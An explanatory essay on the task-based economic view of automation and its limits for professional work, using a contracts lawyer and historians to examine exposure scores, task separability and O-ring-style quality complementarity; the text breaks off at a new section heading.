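# Can professional work be split into tasks for AI? The task-based view of automation and its limits

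## What the task-based view of automation says

The task-based view of automation is an approach economists use to study how machines change work. They divide the production of a good or service into tasks, ask whether a person or a machine does each task more cheaply, and use the answers to work out what happens to output, employment and pay. Economists developed the approach to explain the effects of office computers and factory robots. It is now also a common starting point for estimates of how artificial intelligence will affect professional work.

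Suppose a small manufacturer hires a lawyer to advise on a supply contract. The lawyer's tasks might be to interview the client about what the deal is for, read the supplier's draft and mark the unusual clauses, look up the statutes and court decisions that apply, draft replacement clauses, negotiate with the supplier's lawyer, and advise the client whether to sign. If an AI system could do the reading, research and drafting, what would happen to the lawyer?

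In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considered a more extreme case, in which AI does 90 percent of a job. He was optimistic that people would spend their time on the other 10 percent and get far more done. The economist Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that lawyers in that position might instead have less work to do, so fewer of them would find jobs. Another possibility, which tends to be missed in a list of tasks, is that a lawyer who has not read the draft may negotiate badly.

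A task is a unit of work with its own output, such as a marked-up draft. A job is the set of tasks that an employer hires one worker to do. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) defines an occupation as a combination of jobs with different task profiles, so a contracts lawyer and a trial lawyer can share an occupation but have few daily tasks in common. Partial delegation means that AI does some of a job's tasks and a person does the rest. An interpretive profession, such as history, translation, radiology or law, is an occupation whose main product is a judgement about what a text, image, record or person's situation means.

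### How the model assigns work

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use the example of a shirt. Producing one involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts, and marketing and transporting the shirt. In principle, either labour or capital (including machines and software) can do each of these tasks.

Write W for the hourly wage and R for the hourly rental price of the machine. Write a(x) for the number of units of task x that a worker finishes in an hour, and m(x) for the number that the machine finishes. Then:

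amount of task x done = a(x) × hours of labour + m(x) × hours of machine time

cost of one unit of task x = the smaller of W / a(x) and R / m(x)

The firm gives the task to people or machines, whichever costs less. If the technology does not exist yet, m(x) is zero, so the machine's cost is infinite and the task stays with people.

Here is the rule applied to the supply contract, with invented numbers. The lawyer costs $120 an hour and the machine $30.

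| Task | Lawyer's hours | Lawyer's cost | Machine hours | Machine cost | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview the client | 1 | $120 | – | – | Lawyer |
| Read and mark the draft | 2 | $240 | ⅓ | $10 | Machine |
| Look up the law | 2 | $240 | 1 | $30 | Machine |
| Draft replacement clauses | 1 | $120 | 5 | $150 | Lawyer |
| Negotiate | 2 | $240 | – | – | Lawyer |
| Advise whether to sign | 1 | $120 | – | – | Lawyer |

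For the reading, a(x) is half a draft an hour and m(x) is three, so each draft costs 120 / 0.5 = $240 with the lawyer and 30 / 3 = $10 with the machine. AI can do three of the six tasks, but the firm hands over only two. It leaves the drafting to the lawyer, who is still cheaper because the machine takes so many attempts to produce a usable clause. If the wage rose to $160, the firm would give the drafting to the machine as well, even with no change in the technology. Whether a firm gives AI a task it can do therefore depends on pay.

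The plus sign in the first equation reflects the assumption that worker and machine are perfect substitutes within a task. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends this for narrowly defined tasks with the example of a welding robot, which for practical purposes replaces a human welder at welding car parts. Restrepo also notes that the assumption can be relaxed, either because the machine may need operators or because customers may value the human version differently, as some do when they call a helpline.

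Across tasks the picture is very different. A firm cannot make up for a missing negotiation with extra research, so tasks are complements: more of one makes the others more valuable. The usual way to write this is

Y = ( ∫ y(x)^((λ−1)/λ) dx )^(λ/(λ−1))

where Y is final output, y(x) is the amount of task x, and λ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily more of one task makes up for less of another. At λ = 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the task quantities. Suppose a firm doubles half of its tasks and leaves the other half alone. Output then rises by a third. Even an unlimited supply of the first half could only double it. In the limiting case, the one that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes, λ is zero and a unit of output needs every task on the list.

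### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Before automation, the contract took nine hours of a lawyer's time and cost $1,080. Afterwards, it takes five hours and costs $640, including $40 for the machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo split the consequences for workers into separate effects.

The four lost hours are the displacement effect. Capital has taken over tasks that labour used to do, and labour's share of the cost has fallen from 100 percent to about 94 percent. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. The service is cheaper, so clients buy more of it, and each extra contract needs five hours of interviewing, drafting, negotiating and advising. If clients' orders rise from 100 contracts to 180, the lawyers work as many hours as before. If orders rise only to 120, the lawyers' hours fall by a third.

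The balance depends on how much money the machine saves. If the reading and the research cost $230 each by machine, the firm would still automate them, since $230 is less than $240, and the lawyer would still lose four hours of work. But the contract would now cost $1,060, only $20 less than before. Hardly any client would order a second one because of that discount, so the productivity effect would be close to zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" and regard them as a greater threat to employment and wages than brilliant ones. Their example is automated customer service.

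The remaining effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, occurs when technology creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, bringing labour back into production. Radiography, for example, created the occupation of radiologist. Using earlier data on job titles, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose titles or tasks had changed.

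Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States, displacement reduced labour demand by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent a year. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced it by 0.7 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. They inferred these figures from each industry's labour share rather than by observing machines take over tasks. After removing the changes that wages and capital prices could explain, they attributed an unexplained fall in the labour share to automation and an unexplained rise to new tasks.

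### From routine tasks to new ones

Joseph Zeira had modelled growth as the transfer of production from labour to capital in 1998, but the habit of describing *jobs* through their tasks owes most to Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They wanted to know why firms that bought computers also hired more graduates, and they began by asking what computers do. A task is routine, in their definition, if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. It is non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down as code, often because the people who do it rely on tacit knowledge. Their model has one line:

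Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

The model adds computers (C) to routine labour (L_R), so computers can replace that labour. It multiplies this sum by non-routine labour (L_N), which therefore becomes more valuable as computers get cheaper.

To test this, Autor and colleagues combined US census and survey data for 1960 to 1998 with the Labor Department's ratings of what each occupation involved. Routine work declined from the 1970s on, mostly in industries that were computerising fast. Those industries had shown little such decline in the 1960s, before computers arrived. The model could explain about 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of the explained part came from changes in what people did under the same job title, which a study of occupations alone would have missed.

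They gave legal writing and medical diagnosis as examples of non-routine work, where they expected computers to help people rather than replace them. At the time, somebody had to write the rules a computer followed. Language models learn from examples instead, and they draft contracts without anyone having specified how. The distinction between routine and non-routine work is therefore a much less useful guide to what machines can do. The cost rule still holds, because the change can be described as m(x) rising from zero for many tasks.

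Acemoglu and David Autor generalised the approach in 2011. In their model, workers of low, middle and high skill are spread along a continuous range of tasks, and more skilled workers have the advantage in more complex tasks. This let them distinguish automation from technology that makes a worker better at the same tasks. In the 2019 version, tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, and machines do everything up to a point I. In the simplest case, labour's share of income is N − I. With N = 1 and I = 0.4, workers receive 60 percent. If automation raises I to 0.5, their share falls to 50 percent. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, it returns to 60 percent.

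*Tasks at work*, a handbook chapter by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), gives the most complete statement of the task-based view. In its model, many groups of workers compete for tasks at the margin, so automating one group's work also affects the wages of others. The chapter applies the model to 500 groups of Americans, defined by education, age, gender, race and birthplace, from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by about 12 percent relative to other groups. Automation and new tasks together accounted for 67 to 84 percent of the change in the groups' relative wages.

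### What separability means

In the first equation, the amount of negotiating done depends on the hours spent negotiating and how productive those hours are, but not on who read the draft. The equation therefore assumes separability, meaning that who does one task does not change how well or how cheaply the others are done.

No version of the model treats tasks as unrelated, since they are complements in output. Cheaper reading leads to more contracts, which increases demand for negotiation. But the lawyer's productivity at negotiating stays fixed at half a negotiation an hour, whether the lawyer read the draft closely, skimmed it or never opened it.

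The saving shrinks if the assumption is wrong and reading the draft was how the lawyer learned what to fight for. When the machine does the reading and research, the negotiation then takes four hours instead of two, and the advice takes two hours instead of one. The lawyer's bill rises to $960 and the total to $1,000, so $360 of the $440 saving is lost. A task-by-task comparison would not show this, since $10 is still less than $240. The table could also understate the gain, because a lawyer with four free hours might prepare the negotiation better.

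Several economists have recently built this interdependence between tasks into their models. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb study tasks whose qualities multiply together. They call task-by-task reasoning incomplete because automating one task changes the return to automating the next. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) object that the standard model leaves out the order of tasks and how they are grouped into jobs.

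Outside economics, the complaint is older and broader. *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (Willems, Hotan and colleagues, 2025) adopts the organisation scholars Barley and Beane's criticism of a "reductionist" view of work, in which tasks are bounded elements that a firm can replace one at a time. One of its cases is the Dutch police, who introduced an algorithm to predict crime and then needed a new kind of employee to interpret its predictions for managers. The economic model allows for new tasks, and an economist could reasonably reply that this is one. But the task exists only because of how the police handed over an old one, so a list drawn up beforehand would not have included it. Case studies of this kind show that such things happen, but not how often or at what cost.

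Three assumptions are at work when someone reads a forecast off a list of tasks, and they can fail separately:

- **Completeness.** The list contains everything the worker does that matters to the result. If part of the lawyer's value lies in noticing that the client should not be doing this deal at all, and no line on the list covers it, the forecast will miss it.
- **Cheap hand-over.** Moving a task from the lawyer to the machine costs little beyond the price of the machine. Explaining the client's situation to the software, and checking what comes back, must not eat up the saving.
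- **Separability.** Once the task has moved, the lawyer does the remaining ones as well and as fast as before.

Economists have good reasons for assuming that tasks are separable. If they are, a firm with six tasks makes six comparisons. If they are not, it has to compare whole arrangements, of which there are 64 for six tasks and more than a million for twenty. Demirer and colleagues show that a firm can still find its best arrangement in their model, but the method is much more complex. Separability also lets economists describe the whole economy with a formula containing a few measurable shares, which makes it possible to apply the model to wage data. The available data are also limited, because O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, does not record the order in which people perform those tasks.

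The simplification also lets the task model explain wage trends that contradict older models. Those models assumed that technology only made workers or capital more productive at everything, which implied that progress favouring skilled workers would raise the pay of unskilled ones too. In the United States, however, the real wages of less-educated workers stagnated or fell. The task model can also explain the decline of routine jobs and the falling share of income that goes to labour. Restrepo finds wide qualitative support for the model in studies of robots and other automation technologies.

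The task-based view leaves much unexplained even about the labour-market outcomes it was designed to explain. Americans have become much better educated since 1980, which should have made less-educated workers scarcer and better paid. Demand must therefore have shifted away from these workers by more than their wages alone suggest, and Acemoglu and colleagues cannot explain about 82 percent of that shift. The measured effect of lost tasks on hours worked is also nearly three times the maximum their model allows. They suspect the problem is the assumption of competitive labour markets, and neither discrepancy specifically implicates the assumption of separability.

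The larger worry for the interpretive professions is that much of the evidence comes from welding, machining, assembly and clerical processing. On an assembly line, engineers had divided the work into stations, each with a defined input and output, long before a robot took one over. Nurski (2024), in *AI at work*, accepts the task view as a good starting point but argues that a task's effect on workers depends on the jobs, processes and organisations around it. In a factory, people have already designed these, whereas a lawyer's six tasks are mostly a description, written afterwards, of work that one person did in their head.

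## How a job is turned into an exposure score, with historians as the example

Most researchers rely on O*NET's descriptions of American occupations. They use them to calculate an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's task list AI can do or speed up. They rate each task for what AI can do, multiply each rating by a weight for how much the task matters, and add up the results.

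O*NET describes each task in a sentence or so. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) counts 18,796 task statements for 923 occupations in the February 2026 release. The weights come from surveys in which people in the occupation say whether each task is part of their job, rate its importance from 1 to 5, and report how often they do it. Historians' tasks include doing research and publishing it, gathering data from archives, court records and diaries, judging how authentic and significant the data are, and advising institutions on the customs of a period. Campbell, a historian at Cambridge, grants in *The Historian in the Age of AI* (2025) that this may be a credible picture of the trade, but objects to what other researchers then did with it.

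### Whole occupations or single tasks

Frey and Osborne started from whole occupations rather than single tasks. In a paper first circulated in 2013, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, trained a classifier to extend the labels to 702 occupations, and concluded that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn instead used survey answers about what individual workers did, and estimated an average of 9 percent across 21 countries.

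Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from whether researchers rate whole occupations or individual workers' jobs. Suppose there are 100 bookkeepers, of whom 20 only keep ledgers and 80 also discuss finances with clients. A researcher who rates the occupation as a whole and decides it is automatable counts all 100 as at risk. One who looks at each bookkeeper's own work might count only 20. The two estimates predate today's language models, so neither is a guide to what AI can do in 2026.

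### The 50 percent rule

The best-known method for rating how exposed tasks are to language models comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023), written by a team led by OpenAI. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces the scores from that paper through many later studies, a large share of them meant for policymakers.

Under this rubric, a task is directly exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. Some tasks would meet that test only with extra software built on the model, such as a link to a firm's records, and these form a separate category. Everything else is unexposed. Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated the tasks. The score is a weighted sum:

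exposure of an occupation = Σ (weight of task × rating of task)

The weights add up to 1. The rating is 1 for direct exposure, δ for exposure that needs extra software, and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually set δ at 0.5.

This example scores the contracts lawyer's six tasks, using equal weights and invented ratings. A model alone could halve the time it takes to read the draft, so that task gets 1. Halving the time it takes to look up the law would require a model connected to a legal database, so that task gets 0.5. Drafting gets 0 because sorting through bad attempts would keep the lawyer from saving half the time. The interview, the negotiation and the advice also get 0. The score is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. It would be the same even if the lawyer needed to have read the draft to negotiate well, because the sum has no term for connections between tasks.

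The score depends heavily on δ. The lawyer's score doubles from 0.17 to 0.33 when δ goes from 0 to 1. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) shows that δ also matters on real data, by comparing GPT-4's ratings with those of newer models. If only direct exposure counts, the newer ratings imply 8.6 million exposed workers, against 5.5 million under GPT-4's. If δ is 0.5 or more, the newer ratings imply fewer exposed workers than GPT-4's. So a researcher could report that exposure has risen or fallen, depending on how much credit they give for software that may not exist yet.

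Eloundou and colleagues reported that 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half. These figures describe technical potential. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) notes that the score does not record workers completing tasks with AI. The score also leaves out the price of the AI, so it includes tasks that a firm would still give to a person.

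### How historians came second

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft tried to replace raters' guesses with evidence of how people use AI. They took about 200,000 anonymised US conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and the rest were conversations the user had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each conversation, a language model (GPT-4o) identified the work activity the user was pursuing and the one Copilot was performing. For example, if someone asks how to print a document, the user is operating office equipment and Copilot is training others to use equipment. In 40 percent of conversations, the user's activities and Copilot's did not overlap at all.

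Tomlinson and colleagues matched conversations to the broader activities into which O*NET groups tasks, rather than to the task statements themselves. In their example, an economist compiles and analyses data to forecast market trends. That task falls under "forecast economic, political, or social trends", then "analyze market or industry conditions", and finally "analyzing data or information". The team used the third of these four levels, which has 332 activities. Political scientists, credit analysts and people in 26 other occupations also analyse market conditions.

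They had a good reason for this, since Copilot's logs do not show users' occupations. Dozens of occupations have their own version of a programming task, and nobody could tell from a conversation about code whether the user was a data scientist or a web developer. But this means the historian's score contains no information about historians' use of AI. It combines the activities on historians' task list with what the general public did on Copilot.

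Three measures go into the score:

| Measure | Historians | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.91 | Weighted share of the occupation's activities that are common on Copilot, meaning at least 0.05 percent of all activity |
| Completion | 0.85 | Share of conversations about those activities in which a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged that Copilot had completed the user's task |
| Scope | 0.56 | Share of conversations in which Copilot showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity |

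The formula is:

score = Σ (weight × 1 if the activity is common, otherwise 0 × completion × scope)

Tomlinson and colleagues calculate this once for what users were doing and once for what Copilot was doing, then average the two. The average for historians is 0.48, just below the 0.49 for interpreters and translators.

Multiplying 0.91 by 0.85 by 0.56 gives 0.43 instead, because the score is calculated for each activity and then summed, whereas the table gives averages over the whole occupation. For example, a job might have one common activity (weight 0.9, completion 0.9, scope 0.6) and one rare activity (weight 0.1, completion 0.5, scope 0.2). The rare one adds nothing to the score, which is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.49. But it still lowers the averages, to 0.86 for completion and 0.56 for scope, so the product of the three averages is 0.9 × 0.86 × 0.56 = 0.43.

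These figures are from the first version, from July 2025, the one the press reported. In a revision from late 2026, the historians' score is 0.46. They still rank second, and their coverage, completion and scope have not changed. The revision changed the weighting so that Copilot no longer gets credit for performing tasks that involve touching or moving things. As a result, passenger attendants, who look after travellers on trains, ships and buses, fell from third place to twelfth, although both versions used the same conversations.

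The 0.91 means that activities with 91 percent of the weight in a historian's work passed a popularity threshold, not that AI can do 91 percent of the work. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that such a threshold is arbitrary. Almost no US workers have half their work covered if an activity must make up 1 percent of Copilot use to count, but almost all do if the threshold is 0.01 percent. The researchers therefore advise readers to compare occupations with each other, because the order of occupations barely changes with the threshold.

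### What happened to the archive

Campbell objects mainly to how tasks are regrouped. Three activities account for most of the historians' score: researching historical and social issues, presenting research or technical information, and gathering information from various sources. The last stands in for the O*NET task "gather historical data from sources such as archives, court records, diaries" and so on. A chatbot can gather information from online sources, but it cannot read letters that nobody has scanned, interview a witness, or examine an object.

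The scope measure cannot correct for the loss of the archive from the activity's description. It is supposed to separate deep help from shallow help, so a user who asks what a mitochondrion is, for instance, should count as getting help with only a small part of biological research. But the model that rated scope was told to consider the activity *across all occupations*. For gathering information, that includes a great deal of ordinary looking-up, and the historian's archive visit is a tiny part of the total.

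The scope ratings are not very reliable. Three of the Microsoft researchers rated a sample of conversations, and their agreement with the model's ratings ranged from 0 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did not agree very well with each other either (0.12 to 0.66).

Campbell also complains, correctly, that nobody checked whether Copilot's answers about the past were true. GPT-4o-mini judged whether Copilot had completed the task. Its judgements matched users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings quite well when averaged over an activity, but only weakly for single conversations (a correlation of 0.28). Neither a user's approval nor another model's judgement would reveal a plausible but invented source. Campbell misreads the 0.85 as "85% accuracy", but its actual meaning strengthens the complaint.

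Some of the other criticisms are less fair. Campbell takes "knowledge work" to mean that historians merely know things, while the study uses the term for non-routine and creative problem-solving. Campbell also treats the finding that Copilot is worse at analysis than at research and writing as an admission that it cannot do the historian's real work. But the activities with poor feedback were things like processing data and calculating financial figures, which take different skills from judging whether a doubtful diary is reliable. The study has no direct evidence of how well Copilot can judge a source like that.

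Tomlinson and colleagues warned that it "would be a mistake" to infer job losses from a high overlap with AI, and they never said that historians would lose their jobs. They pointed out that if AI made software developers 50 percent more productive, firms might hire fewer developers or more, and that usage data cannot show which. After news outlets turned the ranking into lists of doomed and safe careers, the researchers published a clarification that their aim was to show where AI might be useful.

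Campbell mentions historians using AI to transcribe oral history interviews, turn handwriting into text, and make a first attempt at finding broad themes in more sources than one person could read. Each of these tasks has its own output, which a historian can then work on. Campbell also describes a study in *Nature* that split up a historian's work. A team of epidemiologists, mathematicians and economists studied the Great Fear, a wave of rural panic in France in 1789. They had ChatGPT extract information from Georges Lefebvre's 1932 book on the panic, fed it into a model of how diseases spread, and concluded that the panic had spread by rational rumour. ChatGPT did the extraction, Lefebvre had done the archival work some ninety years earlier, and people with no training in history did the interpretation. Campbell has little faith in the result.

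### Do different raters agree?

Scores based on usage also depend on the platform. Tomlinson and colleagues found much less use of Copilot for computing and mathematics than other researchers had found for Anthropic's Claude, and *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares occupational rankings from several platforms because each reaches different workers. Scores based on ratings of task statements avoid this problem but depend on the rater.

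Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) apply Eloundou and colleagues' rubric to identical tasks. The highest mean exposure score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement fell as low as 57 percent. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin reports that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14 to 51 percent across these models and GPT-4. Progress in AI since 2023 cannot explain this spread, because the three newer models belong to roughly the same generation and progress should have shifted their scores by similar amounts.

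The choice of model can also change a study's conclusions. When Yin and colleagues related exposure to outcomes in US counties, they found a significant negative effect with one model's scores and a positive but not significant effect with another's.

According to Lund and colleagues, disagreement was greatest for supervisors and for occupations that mix mental and physical work, and smallest where the work was purely physical or purely linguistic. They think this shows that the rubric fails where judgement and relationships matter most. They may be right, but the same pattern could also appear if the work involved no judgement. A task that is half physical is close to the 50 percent line, so a slightly different reading of the sentence can move it across.

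Other studies found much less disagreement, and they suggest that the rubric is partly responsible for it. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric, which starts with a test for physical work, and three recent models gave occupations average scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), nine models spread each rating over several categories instead of choosing one, and their averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.46. With the original single-category rubric, the average rose to 0.54 and the scores were worse at predicting which workers said they used AI. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) had eight models rate public-sector tasks. Their ratings agreed fairly well overall but less well on absolute levels. Where the ratings differed most, each usually fit a defensible reading of the instructions.

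Even scores from a better rubric would go out of date. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) required newer models to base each rating on retrieved evidence and O*NET's notes about working conditions. Some tasks that used to need extra software had become directly exposed, because AI systems can now browse and use digital tools by themselves. Yet the models put more tasks in the "no exposure" category than GPT-4 had, because the evidence left less room for imagined time savings. The paper recommends treating old scores as dated measurements. Lund and colleagues found that many studies still used the 2023 scores.

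Frank, Ahn and Moro, in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023), compared a decade of exposure scores from different research groups and found that they were not strongly correlated. Some were even negatively correlated. The scores measure different things, including Frey and Osborne's risk of computerisation, suitability for machine learning, and Eloundou and colleagues' time savings from language models, so there is no reason why they should all pick out the same occupations. Scores for language models are much closer to each other. For example, Tomlinson and colleagues' usage-based score has a correlation of 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' predictions.

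Such agreement cannot show that the shared method is sound, because both teams start from O*NET and add up the pieces. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how far occupations can be broken down into tasks, and whether a list of tasks leaves out tacit skills that a competent worker needs. They warned that if a list of tasks misdescribes how people do most of their work, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

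### From exposure to delegability

In October 2026 Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño published an index for AI agents, meaning systems that can browse the web, run code, operate a computer and work for hours towards a goal. They argue that halving the time a task takes is the wrong test for an agent. A radiologist may write a report in half the time with a model's help and still have to read the images and sign. Conversely, a chatbot that could only talk was little help in reconciling a bank statement with a ledger, but an agent with access to both can do the whole thing. So they ask how much of the task a worker could hand over:

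| Level | What the agent can do | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing substantial | The task |
| 1 | Help with drafts, searches and suggestions | Taking part in every step and producing the output |
| 2 | Carry out substantial steps from start to finish | At least one essential step, or reviewing and correcting the work |
| 3 | Complete the task to a competent worker's standard | Assigning the task and accepting the result |

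Two Claude models rated all 18,796 task statements, and the lower rating counted when they disagreed. When the ratings were weighted by employment in 146 countries, 35.2 percent of task time was at level 2 or 3, with only 2.5 percent at level 3. Clerical jobs had by far the largest share at level 3. Almost 70 percent of professionals' work was at level 2 or above, but very little was at level 3.

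The raters also recorded barriers to using an agent: a need for physical presence, a legal or professional duty for a person to do the task or sign it off (accountability), a need for personal trust, and systems or places that an agent would not normally reach (access). This is more informative than a single number. A rater can mark Campbell's unscanned box of letters as a barrier of access or physical presence, which a rubric about time savings cannot record. Among professionals, lack of access affected 64 percent of the work, trust 50 percent and accountability 45 percent, and many tasks faced more than one barrier.

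The index adds very little as a ranking of occupations, because its correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' scores is 0.93. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had declared in advance that a correlation above 0.80 would mean the index added little beyond exposure, and they report that it failed this test. Their headline figure is 35.3 percent when one model does the rating alone and 51.4 percent when the other does. The ratings also change with the instructions. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, the main model put 38 percent at level 2 or above under neutral instructions and 57 percent when the instructions described it as a coding agent with tools.

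People rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers and put 50 at level 3. The models had put 42 of those 50 at level 2. The disagreement was almost entirely about whether someone still has to check the agent's work.

The index still treats tasks as separable. Each request to the model contained only one task, so the rating for a negotiation could not depend on who had read the contract. Requests were limited to one task because ratings from a trial with 25 tasks per request matched the one-at-a-time ratings too poorly to use. The task ratings then go into a weighted sum, as in the older scores.

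Within a single task, though, one essential human step keeps the whole task at level 2, however much of the rest an agent could do. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño use this to explain why full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person about twelve minutes (by the models' own estimate), since longer tasks tend to contain at least one such step. The result therefore depends on how O*NET's writers divided the work. Suppose one of a task's five equal steps needs a person. Listed as a single task, the work counts as 0 percent fully delegable. If the writers had listed the steps as five separate tasks, the same work could count as 80 percent fully delegable.

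## When one task done badly lowers the value of the rest

An exposure score adds tasks together, so no task can count for more than its own weight. Suppose a contract takes ten equally weighted tasks, and the lawyer does nine perfectly and fails completely at the tenth. A weighted sum gives 90 percent, but the contract may be worth nothing to the client if the failed task was checking that the seller owns what it is selling.

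Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a formula for work like this. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Leaving out capital equipment, the formula is

output = n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker if every task is done perfectly. The quality of a task, q, is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after a particular worker has done it. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or a guaranteed loss of 5 percent of its value. Because the qualities are multiplied together, if nine tasks have a q of 1 and a tenth has a q of 0, the product is worth nothing.

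Small flaws also reduce the total sharply, because the quality of each task multiplies with the rest. Ten tasks done at 0.95 quality produce about 0.60 of the full value, although their average quality is 0.95. If every worker improves to 0.99, the result is about 0.90, which is 50 percent more output. Kremer used this to explain how small differences in skill could lead to enormous differences in pay between rich and poor countries. Extra staff do not make up for lower skill, since two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. A firm whose other workers are excellent has the most to lose from a careless recruit, so it bids the most for a careful one. Kremer suggests this is one reason secretaries earn more at major law firms than at local ones.

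Tasks are quality complements when their qualities multiply to give the value of the output, and the task that limits that value is the bottleneck. If three tasks have qualities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the output has a value of 0.24. Improving the weak task by 0.1 raises that value to 0.32, compared with 0.27 for the same improvement to one of the good tasks.

### What the worker does with the freed time

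In the simplest version of Kremer's model, each task has its own worker, whose skill is fixed. Gans and Goldfarb instead give all the tasks to one worker with limited hours. The idea behind their model is older. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's 2015 argument that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps gain value. Gans and Goldfarb work out when this happens.

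The economist Alex Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, go through the model step by step. A worker has h hours for n tasks. Spending hₛ hours on task s gives it a quality of a × hₛ, where a is the worker's productivity. The tasks are all alike, so the best plan is to spend h/n hours on each. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ, for a rent r. If it automates k tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining n − k:

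output before = (a × h / n)ⁿ

output after = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose the contracts lawyer has one day to read the draft, write new clauses and negotiate. The quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. Working alone, the lawyer gives each task a third of the day, so output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 0.037. Now suppose a machine does the reading at a quality of 0.3. The lawyer can spend half the day on each of the other two tasks, and output roughly doubles to 0.3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.075, even though the machine reads worse than the lawyer did, at 0.3 compared with 0.33.

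Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and it violates the assumption that tasks are separable. In this example, the machine's reading quality can fall to 0.15, less than half the lawyer's, before output drops below what the lawyer achieved alone.

The example simplifies the paper by setting a and h to 1, fixing the number of tasks at three and, so far, treating the machine as free. Its most important assumption, that quality rises in proportion to time, is also in the paper. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the machine would have to be two-thirds as good as the lawyer to raise output. If extra time did nothing for quality, the machine would have to be at least as good as the lawyer.

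The model also leaves out anything the lawyer learns from reading the draft. If not reading it halved the quality of the negotiation, output would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.037 again.

Workers do not always put the time they save into their other tasks. The survey in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) suggests that they take some of it as leisure at work, because the output their employers expect is often fixed or slow to change. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), however, cites Danish research in which chatbot users moved most of their saved time to other work. It also cites an experiment in which Microsoft's Copilot cut the time people spent on email without changing how many tasks they did, or which ones. The focus mechanism also requires the remaining work to get better, and none of these findings shows that it does.

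### Why adoption comes in jumps

Here is the lawyer's output with machines of two different qualities:

| Tasks done by machine | Output, machine quality 0.3 | Output, machine quality 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| One | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Two | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| All three | 0.027 | 0.125 |

The gain from automating a task depends on whether the others are automated too. When the AI's quality is 0.5, automating one task adds 0.088 and automating a second adds 0.125, because the lawyer can then spend the whole day on the third. When its quality is 0.3, automating the second task adds less than automating the first.

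Now suppose each machine rents for 0.1, in the same units as output. At quality 0.5, automating one task leaves 0.125 − 0.1 = 0.025, which is less than the 0.037 the lawyer produces alone. Automating two leaves 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, which is more. So the firm should automate two tasks or none. If the machines improve gradually, the firm rents none at quality 0.48 and two at 0.49.

Labour income can rise too. If firms compete for lawyers and pay them whatever is left after the rent, the lawyer's pay rises from 0.037 to 0.05, even though machines do two-thirds of the tasks. This is the most favourable case for the lawyer. If many lawyers compete for few posts, employers or clients may keep the gain.

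### Ninety years to replace the telephone operator

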